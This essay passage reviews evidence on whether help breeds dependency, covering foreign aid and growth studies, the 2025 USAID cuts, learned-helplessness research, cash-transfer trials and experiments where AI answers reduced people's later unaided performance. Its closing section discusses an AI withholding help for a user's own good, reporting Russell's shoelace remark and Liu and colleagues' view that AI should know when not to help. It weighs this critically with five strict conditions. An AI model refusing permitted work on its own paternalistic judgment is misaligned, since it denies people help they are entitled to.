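Rajan and Subramanian tried to isolate aid that had nothing to do with a country's economic prospects. Donors give more to former colonies, to countries that share their language, and to small countries, where a given sum buys more influence. One would therefore expect Britain to give more per person to Uganda than to India, which is much larger, and more to Uganda than to Senegal, which has stronger ties to France. Rajan and Subramanian used these factors to predict each country's aid, then checked whether countries with higher predicted aid grew faster. This technique, called instrumental variables, works only if the factors affect growth solely through aid.

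Aid had no clear effect in three of the four periods they studied. In the 1990s the estimated effect was negative, but the prediction was least reliable for that decade. They also found no good evidence that aid worked better under good policies, or that any type of aid worked better than another.

They suggested that aid's true effect may be too small to distinguish from everything else that affects a country's growth rate. But good policies did have a visible effect in the same data, so they thought something might be offsetting the benefits of aid.

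Their method has a serious weakness because colonial ties and population size can affect growth in ways other than through aid. A former French colony, for example, may have inherited its courts and currency arrangements from France. Bazzi and Clemens showed in *Blunt Instruments* that hidden problems of this kind may have produced spurious results in a range of published growth studies. Using a different approach, Channing Arndt, Sam Jones and Finn Tarp found in *Aid, Growth, and Development* that aid raises growth over the long run. In his review of the field, Tarp sees very little evidence of consistent harm and expects modest benefits that take 30 years or more to arrive.

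### When countries lose access to cheap loans

A World Bank rule allows a cleaner test. Since 1987, the bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association (IDA), has used a limit on income per person to help decide which countries qualify for grants and cheap loans. The limit was $580 in 1987 and $1,175 in 2010. Donors start to withdraw aid when a country passes the limit, though nothing in particular happens to its economy at that point.

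*The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 countries that rose past the World Bank's income limit for aid between 1987 and 2010. The World Bank cut its aid and other donors followed, so aid fell by about 59 percent as a share of national income. By comparing countries that crossed the limit at different times, the paper estimated that raising aid by one percentage point of national income increases yearly growth by about 0.35 percentage points. Investment seemed to fall along with aid, which may explain the slower growth.

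A country might cross the limit because of a brief boom, such as a good price for its copper, and its growth would then slow whether or not aid mattered. Galiani and colleagues checked for this by allowing for earlier growth and by using a smoothed income trend, and got similar results. But all of these countries had grown past the limit, so aid may have worked better for them than for countries that stayed poor. The estimate also covers only the short run, and any damage to institutions could take decades to appear.

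Galiani and colleagues mainly measured what happens when aid falls, and they note that a cut may do more harm than an equal increase does good. An economy that had come to rely on aid would also slow down after a cut. So the study is good evidence that losing aid harms an economy, but it can't show whether the country would have been worse off if it had never received aid.

Tian (2025), in *Does aid induce foreign direct investment*, used the same income limit in 42 countries and found that when aid fell by 1 percent relative to national income, foreign investment fell by 0.9 percent relative to the size of the economy. Governments that lost aid also became less open to foreign finance. These results contradict Moyo's expectation that foreign investors would take over from donors.

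### Taxes and attention to citizens

These studies can show whether aid helps an economy, but a government might neglect its citizens while the economy grows. In 2003 Sanjeev Gupta and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) compared aid and government revenue in 107 countries. Each extra dollar of grants was associated with about 28 cents less in domestic revenue, while loans, which governments have to repay, were associated with more revenue. That fits Moyo's argument, though governments still kept most of each grant as additional money.

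Later work weakened the finding. Paul Clist and Oliver Morrissey (2011) examined 82 developing countries and found signs that aid had raised tax revenue since the 1980s, perhaps because donors had begun to press for better tax systems and pay for them. Selection affects both studies. A civil war can disrupt tax collection and bring in relief money in the same year, so low tax revenue and high aid may go together even if neither causes the other.

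Findings on how aid affects institutions have also changed over time. Stephen Knack (2001) found that the quality of government, as rated by a firm that advises investors, declined more in countries that received more aid. Sam Jones and Finn Tarp (2016), using more recent data and a broader measure of political institutions, found a small positive effect, which they attributed mostly to aid aimed at improving government.

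Experiments can test one link in the argument, the idea that people watch a government more closely when they pay for it. In an Indonesian district, Laura Paler (2013) led some citizens to think of the local budget as coming from their taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. The first group was more willing to monitor the government. But when Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues (2019) ran similar experiments in Ghana and Uganda, people demanded as much accountability for aid and oil money as for taxes. Both studies measured how citizens responded to a prompt, and neither could test how ministers behave after decades of aid.

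The way donors deliver aid probably matters. Dercon (2026) argues in *Making aid work in the new geopolitical era* that quick successes can weaken the state and entrench dependency, and that aid works where governments are committed to development. For example, a donor who wants results this year may hire nurses directly instead of helping the health ministry learn to run a payroll. More children get vaccinated, but the ministry is no better prepared for when the donor leaves. Moss similarly called donors paying civil servants' salaries "a classic setup for dependency".

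### Exchange rates

Aid can also make a country less able to earn money from exports. When a government receives dollars and sells them for local currency to pay teachers, the local currency tends to rise in value. A flower grower who sells roses in Europe then gets less local money for each one, while her workers' wages stay the same or go up. In a companion paper, Rajan and Subramanian found that exporting industries grew more slowly than other industries in countries that received more aid. Because they compared industries within the same country, a drought or war that held back the whole economy can't easily explain the result. This is some of the best evidence for Moyo's case, although the effect works through prices and doesn't require anyone to lose initiative.

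Overvalued currencies often had causes other than aid. *Economic Development and the Effectiveness of Foreign Aid* (Edwards, 2014) describes how African governments in the 1970s and 1980s kept their currencies overvalued against the advice of donors. In December 1971 Ghana's prime minister devalued the currency. Seventeen days later the army overthrew him, giving the devaluation as one of its main reasons, and the new rulers soon reversed it. Years of inflation and shortages followed. In a regression, Ghana would appear as a poor country with an overvalued currency, but its rulers chose the overvaluation in defiance of their donors.

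Edwards concludes that more regressions across countries will not settle the argument, and that economists need to follow individual countries over many decades.

### Collier's reply to the "aid dependency school"

In the 1990s, the Oxford economist Paul Collier answered the general case against aid in *Aid 'dependency'*, rejecting the analogy with welfare. He found that any effect of aid on a nation's work effort was negligible and might even be positive, because a government with aid can tax less, so people keep more of each extra dollar they earn. Trials of cash transfers to households in poor countries do not contradict this finding.

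But lower taxes may encourage work and also, in Moyo's view, loosen a government's ties to its citizens, so Collier could be right about work and Moyo about accountability.

Collier also denied that aid drives out private investment. After a government reforms its policies, investors may wait for years to see whether the reforms last, and aid can keep the economy growing until they return. Tian's finding that investment falls when aid falls is consistent with this. Collier's claim that aid raises growth under satisfactory policies is now less well supported, because it resembles the result that disappeared when Easterly and colleagues added more data.

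Collier answered the complaint that donors are unreliable by showing that aid had been steadier than governments' own revenue, and that the two tended to move in opposite directions. This made a budget that drew on both safer than one that drew on taxes alone. He thought the aid cuts of the 1990s were one-off events caused by the end of the Cold War and by tight budgets in rich countries. Moss also expected aid to continue, and in 2009 he dismissed Moyo's five-year cutoff as unrealistic because the United States would never "just turn off the tap".

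### The Millennium Villages

Sachs wanted more aid, and the Millennium Villages Project was his chance to show what it could do. From 2005 to 2015, the project gave clusters of villages in ten African countries fertilizer, bed nets, clinics, schools and better water at the same time, on the theory that each would make the others more useful. It was a small version of the big push that he thought would free Africa from its poverty trap.

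The organizers chose the villages themselves rather than at random, and at first they surveyed no similar villages for comparison. Sachs objected to studying people without helping them, and argued that a package of development measures can't be tested like a pill. Michael Clemens and Gabriel Demombynes (2011) showed that this design made it hard to separate the project's effects from changes that were happening anyway. For example, the project reported a steep rise in mobile phone ownership at its Kenyan site, but ownership was rising steeply all over Kenya.

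In 2012 the project's researchers reported in *The Lancet* that child deaths had fallen three times as fast in the villages as in the rural areas of the same countries. Critics pointed out that the two figures covered different years, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

For the final evaluation, Shira Mitchell and colleagues (2018), a team that included Sachs, chose comparison villages after the project had ended, matching them to the project villages using records of earlier conditions. The project villages did better on 30 of 40 outcomes, with the largest gains in farming and health. They owned more assets, but their spending was not clearly higher, and they met only about a third of the project's targets. Because there were no surveys of the comparison villages from 2005, nobody can be sure that the two groups started out alike.

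The British government paid for an independent study of a later site in northern Ghana, where researchers surveyed comparison villages from the start. Edoardo Masset and colleagues found that the project brought some gains but did not lift people out of poverty, and they thought it could have achieved the same benefits for much less money.

Both evaluations are evidence against Sachs's hope of a self-sustaining takeoff. They are also evidence against Moyo's fear, at least at village scale, because ten years of intensive help left people somewhat better off. They provide little evidence about national governments, which kept their own budgets and tax systems throughout.

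### What governments did when American aid fell

On January 20, 2025, the Trump administration paused all foreign aid for 90 days, and about six weeks later it canceled 83 percent of USAID's projects (Cullinan 2026, *One Year Later*). The administration said that American generosity had created a "culture of dependency", according to *A silent crisis*.

Spending fell by less than the cancellations suggest. DevelopmentAid's *One year on* reports that USAID's spending fell by 23 percent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and its new commitments by 43 percent. Britain, France and Germany also cut their aid that year, so aid from Collier's steady donors was no longer steady. It was the first time in nearly 30 years that these three countries and the United States had all cut aid in the same year.

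This is the closest thing to a test of withdrawing aid, but it differs from the withdrawal Moyo proposed. She wanted to give governments five years to prepare, whereas these governments got almost no notice. She also exempted emergency and charitable aid. Moss had pointed out that most American aid to Africa went to health, education and disaster relief, so Moyo's exemption would have spared almost all of it.

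If aid had been replacing taxes, governments that lost it should have started to tax more. The Center for Global Development's *Aid Cuts Are Not Leading to Reforms in Sub-Saharan Africa* examined the budgets of 18 African countries where American aid had been worth at least 0.5 percent of national income. Most governments present their budgets in June, so they had several months to react. Twelve acknowledged the cuts or a wider fall in donor support, but only Tanzania and Sierra Leone proposed to raise more revenue. Tanzania raised taxes on alcohol, imported vehicles, telecommunications, gambling and travel tickets, while Sierra Leone promised a broader tax base without naming any measures. No government moved money from less important programs to protect health care.

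Other observers saw a more active response. The think tank ODI Global found that African governments "responded proactively" and that many quickly raised their health budgets, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. Think Global Health's *What U.S. Withdrawal From the World Health Organization Means for Africa* reports that Ghana removed a cap on how much of its health insurance levy could go to health. Nigeria's parliament added about $200 million to its health budget.

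The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ghana and Nigeria are not in the sample of 18, because American aid made up a smaller share of their economies. Health Policy Watch's *African Leaders Declare End of Aid Era at Nairobi World Health Summit* describes an analysis in which the poorer and more indebted countries, often the largest recipients per person, did and said little about the cuts.

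The governments most used to aid were also the poorest, with the fewest taxpayers and the most debt, so they would have struggled to replace the money even if aid had never changed their habits. This makes it hard to tell whether they had forgotten how to manage without aid, as Moyo's supporters could argue. Some may have been waiting to see whether the aid would return. The study covers only published budgets in the first year, so it misses money that ministries moved later. Still, it is evidence against the idea that cutting aid will quickly make governments raise their own revenue. The Center for Global Development adds that African governments that are reforming their finances are doing so "despite, not because of" the cuts, and that USAID had paid for some of the work on modernizing taxes.

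The United States has since begun to offer a more gradual exit. Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo* reports that by early 2026 the US had signed agreements with 15 African governments, which must increase their own health spending over five years to secure American money. *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*, a later count by the same publication, lists 36 agreements worldwide, worth at least $26.7 billion between 2026 and 2030. The agreements resemble Moyo's five years of notice more than the sudden pause did. In 2001 African governments promised to spend 15 percent of their budgets on health, but in 2024 they spent about 7 percent on average. Aid may have let them delay, or they may have had too little money.

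### Health services and deaths

The US aid freeze affected clinics immediately. In central Uganda, radio stations warned that HIV services would close for 90 days. Devex's *One year after US aid freeze* describes how Juma Bwanika, who had taken HIV drugs daily for 13 years, counted his pills and found they would not last three months. Physicians for Human Rights later reported that patients in Uganda and Tanzania were skipping doses, and that some health workers had kept working without pay. Michael VanRooyen of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative told GBH that the cuts also closed clinics and disrupted the supply of medicines and vaccines (*A year after USAID cuts*, 2026).

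Chatham House's *Africa after USAID* (2025) says that the cuts exposed health systems that had leaned too heavily on a few donors. Those systems certainly relied on aid, but whether this harmed them depends on what the governments would have built without it. People can also rely on aid that does them good. Moss wrote in 2009 that the American AIDS program was keeping 2.1 million Africans alive, and that they would soon die if treatment stopped.

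Nearly all published estimates of deaths from the USAID cuts come from models. One method starts from the cost of saving a life. If a hypothetical health program prevents one death per $5,000 spent, a $50 million cut should cause 10,000 deaths. In June 2025, economists at the Center for Global Development estimated from the announced cancellations that the cuts could cause as many as 500,000 to 700,000 extra deaths a year. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025), based on the year's accounts, put the potential toll at 500,000 to 1,000,000 from the fall in spending, and at 670,000 to 1,600,000 from the fall in commitments.

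Another method compares countries that received more aid in the past with those that received less, and projects the difference forward. A 2025 study in *The Lancet* found that USAID's funding had prevented about 92 million deaths over 21 years, and forecast more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (UCLA Fielding School of Public Health, *Research finds more than 14 million preventable deaths*). The abstract, as quoted by the blog The Jackpot, gives a range of 8.5 to 19.7 million for the forecast. A February 2026 study of cuts by all donors used data from 93 countries. It forecast 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if current trends continue (HealthDay, *Slashed Foreign Aid May Cost 9.4 Million Lives by 2030, Study Says*, 2026) and about 23 million in a more severe case (Collins, *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*, 2026).

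These projections have the same problem as research on aid and growth, which is that donors don't choose countries at random. The evidence behind them is stronger, though, because trials show that HIV drugs and bed nets save lives, while no trial shows that aid produces growth. The totals also depend on how much money donors actually withdraw and whether anyone replaces it. Lee Crawfurd of the Center for Global Development told CNN that the precise numbers should be treated with caution, though he thought the overall conclusion, that large numbers of people will die, was probably right.

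Observed deaths are much harder to find. Rubio and Elon Musk, who led the effort to close USAID, have said that nobody has linked any deaths to the cuts. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine et al., 2026) describes three children who died after the funding stopped and whose parents say the loss of medical services played a role. If the parents are right about the cause, these cases refute a claim that there were no deaths, but they can't show how many there were. In November 2025, Atul Gawande, who had run USAID's global health work, spoke of hundreds of thousands of deaths (Feldscher, 2025, *USAID shutdown has led to hundreds of thousands of deaths*). His figure came from a model rather than a count.

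The cuts also made deaths harder to count. CNN reports that many of the clinics that compiled death records have closed, and Think Global Health's *Restoring the Lost Records of U.S. Global Health* notes that the government took down USAID's public archive, which researchers need as a baseline. The Center for Global Development's *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* calls for representative surveys in places that depend on emergency aid. Without such surveys, the lack of a confirmed death toll is weak evidence that the toll is small.

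## Whether help weakens the will and ability to act alone

Senior and Murray thought that help could change people themselves, making them give up sooner and attempt less. Hours worked, earnings and benefit claims are only indirect evidence of this, but psychologists and economists have also tested it more directly.

### Learned helplessness

Psychologists have a theory of how free help might make someone passive. In the 1960s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs electric shocks they could not stop. Later they put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs normally learn this easily, but most of these dogs never did.

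Two graduate students, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, suspected that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. They tested this in 1967, as Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recount in *From helplessness to controllability*. Some dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each had a partner that received the same shocks but could not end them. A third group got no shocks. Only the partners later failed to learn to jump the barrier. Because they had received the same shocks as the dogs with panels, the harm must have come from the lack of control.

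Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, reviewed the effects of such events on motivation, thinking and emotion. In their theory, an animal controls an outcome if, for at least one thing it can do,

P(outcome | act) ≠ P(outcome | no act)

If nothing the animal does changes the probability of an outcome, it has no control over that outcome. The animal learns this, expects the same in future, and stops trying even where trying would work.

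By this definition, nobody controls an unconditional payment. A woman on a guaranteed income gets her $1,000 whether she works or not, so both probabilities are 1. Maier and Seligman expected pleasant events to have the same effect as shocks, so that animals that got food whatever they did would later be slow to learn to get it themselves. If people react the same way, they learn to be passive from unconditional help, and a work requirement might prevent this.

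Early tests of this prediction gave conflicting results. Goodkin reported in 1976 that hungry animals that had received free food were slower to learn to escape a shock. But they may have got used to sitting still, which would slow them down whatever they believed about control. Tiggemann (1981), in *Noncontingent Success versus Noncontingent Failure and Learned Helplessness*, tested 40 psychology students and found that those who had succeeded regardless of what they did were later worse at stopping a buzzer, as were those who had failed regardless. However, Benson and Kennelly (1975), in *Learned Helplessness*, found that people who were repeatedly told they were right while working on unsolvable problems did not become helpless afterwards.

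Tiggemann's study had 40 students in four groups, so its result could easily be due to chance. Undeserved praise in a laboratory is also a poor proxy for rent money, because the students could not use the praise for anything.

### Why the theory changed

In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that they had the theory backwards. Experiments on rats had shown that passivity is the default, unlearned reaction to prolonged shock. Animals instead learn that they have control, and this switches the passivity off.

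Baratta and colleagues describe how shocks activate brainstem cells that release serotonin, which heightens fear and suppresses attempts to escape. If a rat discovers that turning a wheel ends the shock, part of its prefrontal cortex quiets those cells. The same pathway then responds more readily to later trouble, even trouble the rat can't control. Rats that learned to stop a shock in adolescence were still protected eight weeks later, as adults.

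The new account explains why helplessness usually wore off within two or three days. A learned belief should have lasted longer, but the brainstem cells stay oversensitive for only a few days.

The revised theory gives no reason to expect free food to make an animal passive, because nothing bad has happened to set off the reaction. A failed harvest or an eviction resembles an inescapable shock much more than a monthly payment does. A family with some money can do more about either, so cash should, if anything, protect people from helplessness.

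But the revision also gives critics of free help a better argument than the original theory did. The rats became resilient only by overcoming something unpleasant. Baratta and colleagues suggest that someone who experiences only positive events may never build up this protection. A helper who removed every difficulty from a person's life could therefore leave that person fragile.

No cash program comes close to doing that. The evidence for the mechanism also comes mainly from male rats. Female rats learned to stop the shock just as well, but in the standard experiment this did not protect them. It is too early to base a policy for people on these results.

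### Sense of control and well-being in cash trials

The most encouraging results come from the German trial of €1,200 a month. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients felt more autonomous than the control group by 0.32 standard deviations, a gain that would move someone from the middle of the control group to above about 63 percent of it. Recipients also reported better mental health, more satisfaction with life and a stronger sense of purpose.

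Most of these gains lasted after the payments ended. A combined index of mental health and well-being was 0.38 standard deviations higher among recipients than in the control group during the payments, and 0.36 higher 18 months after the last one. If the payments had weakened people, recipients should have felt worse than the control group once the money stopped. But they may still have had savings to draw on, since they had saved about €450 a month more than the control group, or roughly €16,000 over the three years.

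All of these results are self-reported. The researchers also first asked about autonomy after the payments had started, so they could not check whether the two groups had felt equally autonomous beforehand.

OpenResearch's *How Does Unconditional Cash Affect Health?* reports that the American trial of $1,000 a month produced large improvements in stress, mental distress and food security in the first year, but these had faded by the second, while participants were still receiving the money. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found no improvement in mental health after the first year and could rule out even small effects on many outcomes.

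OpenResearch suggests that government pandemic relief boosted the early gains, and that inflation and the end of the relief then eroded them. But the control group lived through the same changes, so this explains the fading only if the cash helped more while people were also receiving relief. Recipients may also have got used to the money. Whatever the cause, the gains faded but did not become losses.

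Bohmann and colleagues think the German payments worked better because recipients could decide for themselves how to spend the money. The Germans lived alone when they joined the trial, while the American households averaged three people, who probably shared the payments. Nearly all the Germans had jobs, compared with 58 percent of the Americans. The American recipients also cut back on work, which can provide company and daily structure. These explanations are plausible, but the two trials differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

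There is less evidence on aspirations. OpenResearch's *How does unconditional cash affect employment?* reports that among people looking for a job, recipients were 5.5 percentage points more likely to insist on interesting or meaningful work. The researchers made so many comparisons that the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, some of the recipients' extra time without a job may reflect ambition rather than passivity.

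In Stockton, California, 131 people got $500 a month for two years. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) found that the recipients reported less mental distress and more agency than a control group of 200. Bohmann and colleagues nonetheless count Stockton among the trials in rich countries that found no lasting improvement in mental health.

In poorer countries, cash usually makes people somewhat happier. Bohmann and colleagues cite a review by McGuire and colleagues (2022), which found average gains of 0.07 standard deviations in mental health and 0.13 in life satisfaction. In the Kenyan trial, Banerjee and colleagues found that recipients were more satisfied with life and less depressed.

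*Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (2020) reports a trial in Rwanda that compared cash grants with a job-training program funded by USAID. Cash increased well-being at every grant size, but people's belief that their own actions determine what happens to them rose clearly only among those who got both cash and training.

Having money also doesn't guarantee a say in how it's spent. *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (2023) reports on payments to women in Afghanistan under Taliban rule. Recipients were 28 percentage points more likely to report being happy but had no more say over financial decisions than women in the control group. The researchers had predicted this before they began.

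Cash has not clearly made people feel less able to run their lives, but it has raised their happiness more often than their sense of control. GiveDirectly and OpenResearch say cash increases agency, and they are right in the sense that people with more money have more options. It is less certain that recipients come to see themselves as more capable.

### The words that come with a payment

How recipients see themselves may depend partly on what the helper tells them. Catherine Thomas and colleagues tested this in *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity* (2020). They gave a cash payment to 565 residents of low-income settlements in Nairobi and randomly varied the message that came with it. Some people heard that the money was meant to relieve poverty, which is how large African cash programs usually describe their aid. Others heard that it would help them pursue their individual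 goals, or that it would help them and their community advance together.

Recipients then chose between videos that taught business skills and videos that were only for entertainment. Both empowering messages increased people's confidence in their abilities and their expectations of getting ahead. But only the message about community clearly led more people to choose the business videos, and only that message reduced recipients' shame about receiving aid.

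Everyone in the experiment got money, so it can't show the effect of the payment itself. Choosing a video is also a small decision, and people made it soon after hearing the message. Still, the result suggests that treating recipients as needy can discourage them a little. Some of the passivity that critics attribute to free money may therefore come from how people talk about recipients, and a charity can change its own message without giving less.

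### Fraction problems with an AI that disappears

Cash trials mostly measure agency by asking people questions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what people did after receiving a different kind of help, an AI that could do the task for them. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each.

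In the first experiment, participants worked on 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the assistant each problem with its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the AI without warning and asked everyone to solve the last three problems alone.

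Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and there was no penalty for wrong ones. Participants could skip a problem by clicking a button. Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of low persistence, since anyone willing to try could at least enter a guess.

The table shows how people did on the last three problems in each experiment.

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
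|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7%, within chance |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. To make sure everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But participants with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with a few exclusions for inattention, this removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, which would have made the AI look more harmful than it was.

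In the second experiment, everyone began with three easy problems and no AI, and the researchers used those problems to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions to the easy problems and later took it away, in case losing something on the screen was distracting. The gap in solved problems was 6 percentage points, much smaller than the 17 in the first experiment, though chance would rarely produce even a 6-point gap in a group this size.

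The evidence that people gave up sooner is weaker. People who had used the AI clearly skipped more problems in the first experiment and in the reading experiment, which used practice questions for a college entrance exam. In the second fraction experiment, which was the largest, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Skipping doesn't account for the whole gap in solved problems. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI solved roughly 79 percent of the problems they attempted, compared with 83 percent for the control group.

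Liu and colleagues suggest that people might give up sooner because their own pace frustrates them after they watch an AI solve problems in seconds, or because they may never find out what they can do alone. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the control group had just practiced on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many people with the AI had practiced on far fewer. In that case, the people with the AI missed a chance to improve their skill but did not lose any they already had.

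Missed practice still matters if dependency is defined by comparing people with how they would have fared without help. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the difference lasts even a day or grows with months of use. The participants also received fixed pay, which gave them little reason to struggle with a fraction problem. They might try harder in an exam or at work.

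### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI. Those who had asked it for answers did worst on the final problems.

| How people used the AI | Number | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
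| Control group, no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the AI, so selection, rather than harm from the answers themselves, could explain the difference between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints. Someone who dislikes fractions, or who wants to finish quickly and get paid, is more likely both to ask for answers and to skip problems later.

The results for people who ignored the AI show a selection effect. Like the control group, they solved their problems without help, yet they later solved 89 percent, compared with the control group's 77 percent. The AI's answers can't have caused that difference, because these people never asked for any. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. All the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but those may not have been hard enough to reveal such differences.

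Bastani and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on this point, because they randomly assigned the kind of AI each student got in a trial of about 1,000 high-school students practicing mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better in practice than students without it, then 17 percent worse on an exam taken without AI. Other students had a version designed to tutor them by guiding them through a problem instead of solving it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that this design largely removed the harm.

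The students' schoolwork also had consequences for them, unlike the fraction problems in the online experiments. Together, the two studies are good evidence that giving people finished answers can hold back their learning, and that a different form of help can avoid most of the damage.

### Programmers, doctors and students outside the laboratory

Adults learning something new for work can also learn less when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked professional software engineers to use an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 0.74 standard deviations lower on a quiz about the library afterwards and did not finish the work clearly faster. Engineers who handed tasks over to the AI tended to learn less than those who stayed involved, but the engineers chose how to use it, so this comparison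 has the same weakness as the one between answers and hints.

These engineers failed to learn a new skill, but losing an old one would be more worrying. The best-known evidence of that comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at several clinics that had introduced an AI to help spot adenomas. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterwards.

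That is a large drop, and missing an adenoma can be fatal. But the study compared two periods, not two randomly chosen groups of doctors. The clinics' patients or workload may have changed over the same months, or doctors may have used the AI only for certain kinds of cases. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* treats the result as a reason for concern, not proof that AI caused the decline.

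*Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a much longer period, using millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that students could easily hand to an AI with problems they could not, and accounts for whether anyone was supervising them. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on math problems and what they learned from them. The study did not assign AI use at random either, but the scale of its data makes it less likely that the short experiments picked up only a passing mood.

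The most recent experiments have found less harm, but also little lasting benefit. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (October 2026), people played a board game with 64 discs. Those with an AI adviser finished with 27 discs on average, compared with 22 for those without one. When the AI group played alone afterwards, they had no reliable advantage, and those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse. The AI group still rated their own success more highly than people who had never had the AI rated theirs.

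*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), also from October, followed students learning to write mathematical proofs. Students with earlier access to AI help scored higher on homework but did not do clearly better on new proofs. Students less confident in their abilities used the AI more, and those who sent more messages to its chatbot scored lower on the next exam. Struggling students have more reason to ask for help, so the messages may not have caused the lower scores.

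In both studies, performance with AI was a poor guide to performance without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found the same for logic puzzles. Once the AI was gone, people who had asked it for help solved 3.4 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.9 for people who had never asked. Their results with the AI had overstated how well they would do without it. So when a student gets every homework question right with AI, she and her teacher may not realize she is falling behind.

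### Trials in which people learned more with AI

AI help can also leave people better at working alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was largest among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had access to it.

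*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which participants worked on a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it unaided. Earlier access to AI did no detectable harm to their answers, and it modestly helped people with less education. Because the questions were about the same problem, a better understanding of that problem could by itself explain the gain.

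How an AI explains its advice can also matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) in which people chose exercises for others with an AI's advice. They later made better choices on their own when the AI had contrasted its recommendation with an alternative than when it had only explained the recommendation.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that help from an AI in itself weakens people. A good explanation gives a learner something to use on the next problem, while a copied answer usually doesn't unless the learner works out why it is right.

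### Why money and finished answers differ

People get better at most things by doing them, so the effect of help depends on how much it leaves for them to do. A Kenyan woman who receives $500 still has to decide what to do with it, and if she opens a shop, she has to bargain with suppliers, keep track of debts and work out why the soap isn't selling. The money arrives whatever she does, so in Maier and Seligman's terms she has no control over the payment, but she has a good deal of control over what comes of it.

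Now suppose an AI does the calculations, chooses the stock and writes to the suppliers for her. The shop may do better, but she gets less practice at running it. If the AI then disappears, she may be worse at running a shop than a neighbor who spent a year learning from her own mistakes.

Asking the AI works every time, so she has complete control over whether she gets an answer. This isn't learned helplessness, but she lacks experience of finding answers herself, and she may not notice that until she needs it.

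The two kinds of help overlap somewhat. Cash can also remove practice if someone uses it to leave a job and loses skills the job had kept fresh. This may partly explain why some recipients in Seattle and Denver ended up in less demanding occupations. And a finished answer can work like money when it is a means to something larger. A weaver who uses AI to translate her letters to foreign buyers gets no better at their language, but she may learn a lot about exporting cloth.

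The harm in these experiments also appeared only after the AI was gone. An adult who always has a calculator loses little by being slow at fractions, but a child may lose much more because, as Liu and colleagues point out, someone who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. A doctor who can no longer spot an adenoma without help will miss adenomas when the software fails, and is also less able to notice when the software is wrong.

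## Whether the evidence justifies an AI in withholding help

If finished answers can leave people less able to manage alone, an AI that cares about them might sometimes have good reason to refuse. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces, as parents do once a child is old enough to learn.

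Withholding help for someone's own good is justified only if five things are true:

1. Help of this kind lowers the recipient's agency.
2. The loss lasts.
3. The loss outweighs the good that the help would do.
4. No other form of help would do the good without the loss.
5. The helper can tell when all of this is true.

All five have to hold for the same person and the same piece of help. Even the shoelace example doesn't clearly meet all five, because the parent can help in another way, by showing the child how to make the loops instead of tying the knot herself.

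### Writers who want AI to hold back

Liu and colleagues imagine a mentor whose student keeps asking her for help with coding problems. She solves a few, then realizes that he is coming to rely on her instead of learning to code, and talks to him about the value of persisting. The researchers conclude that AI should also know when not to help, and that developers should care about what people can do without it as well as with it.

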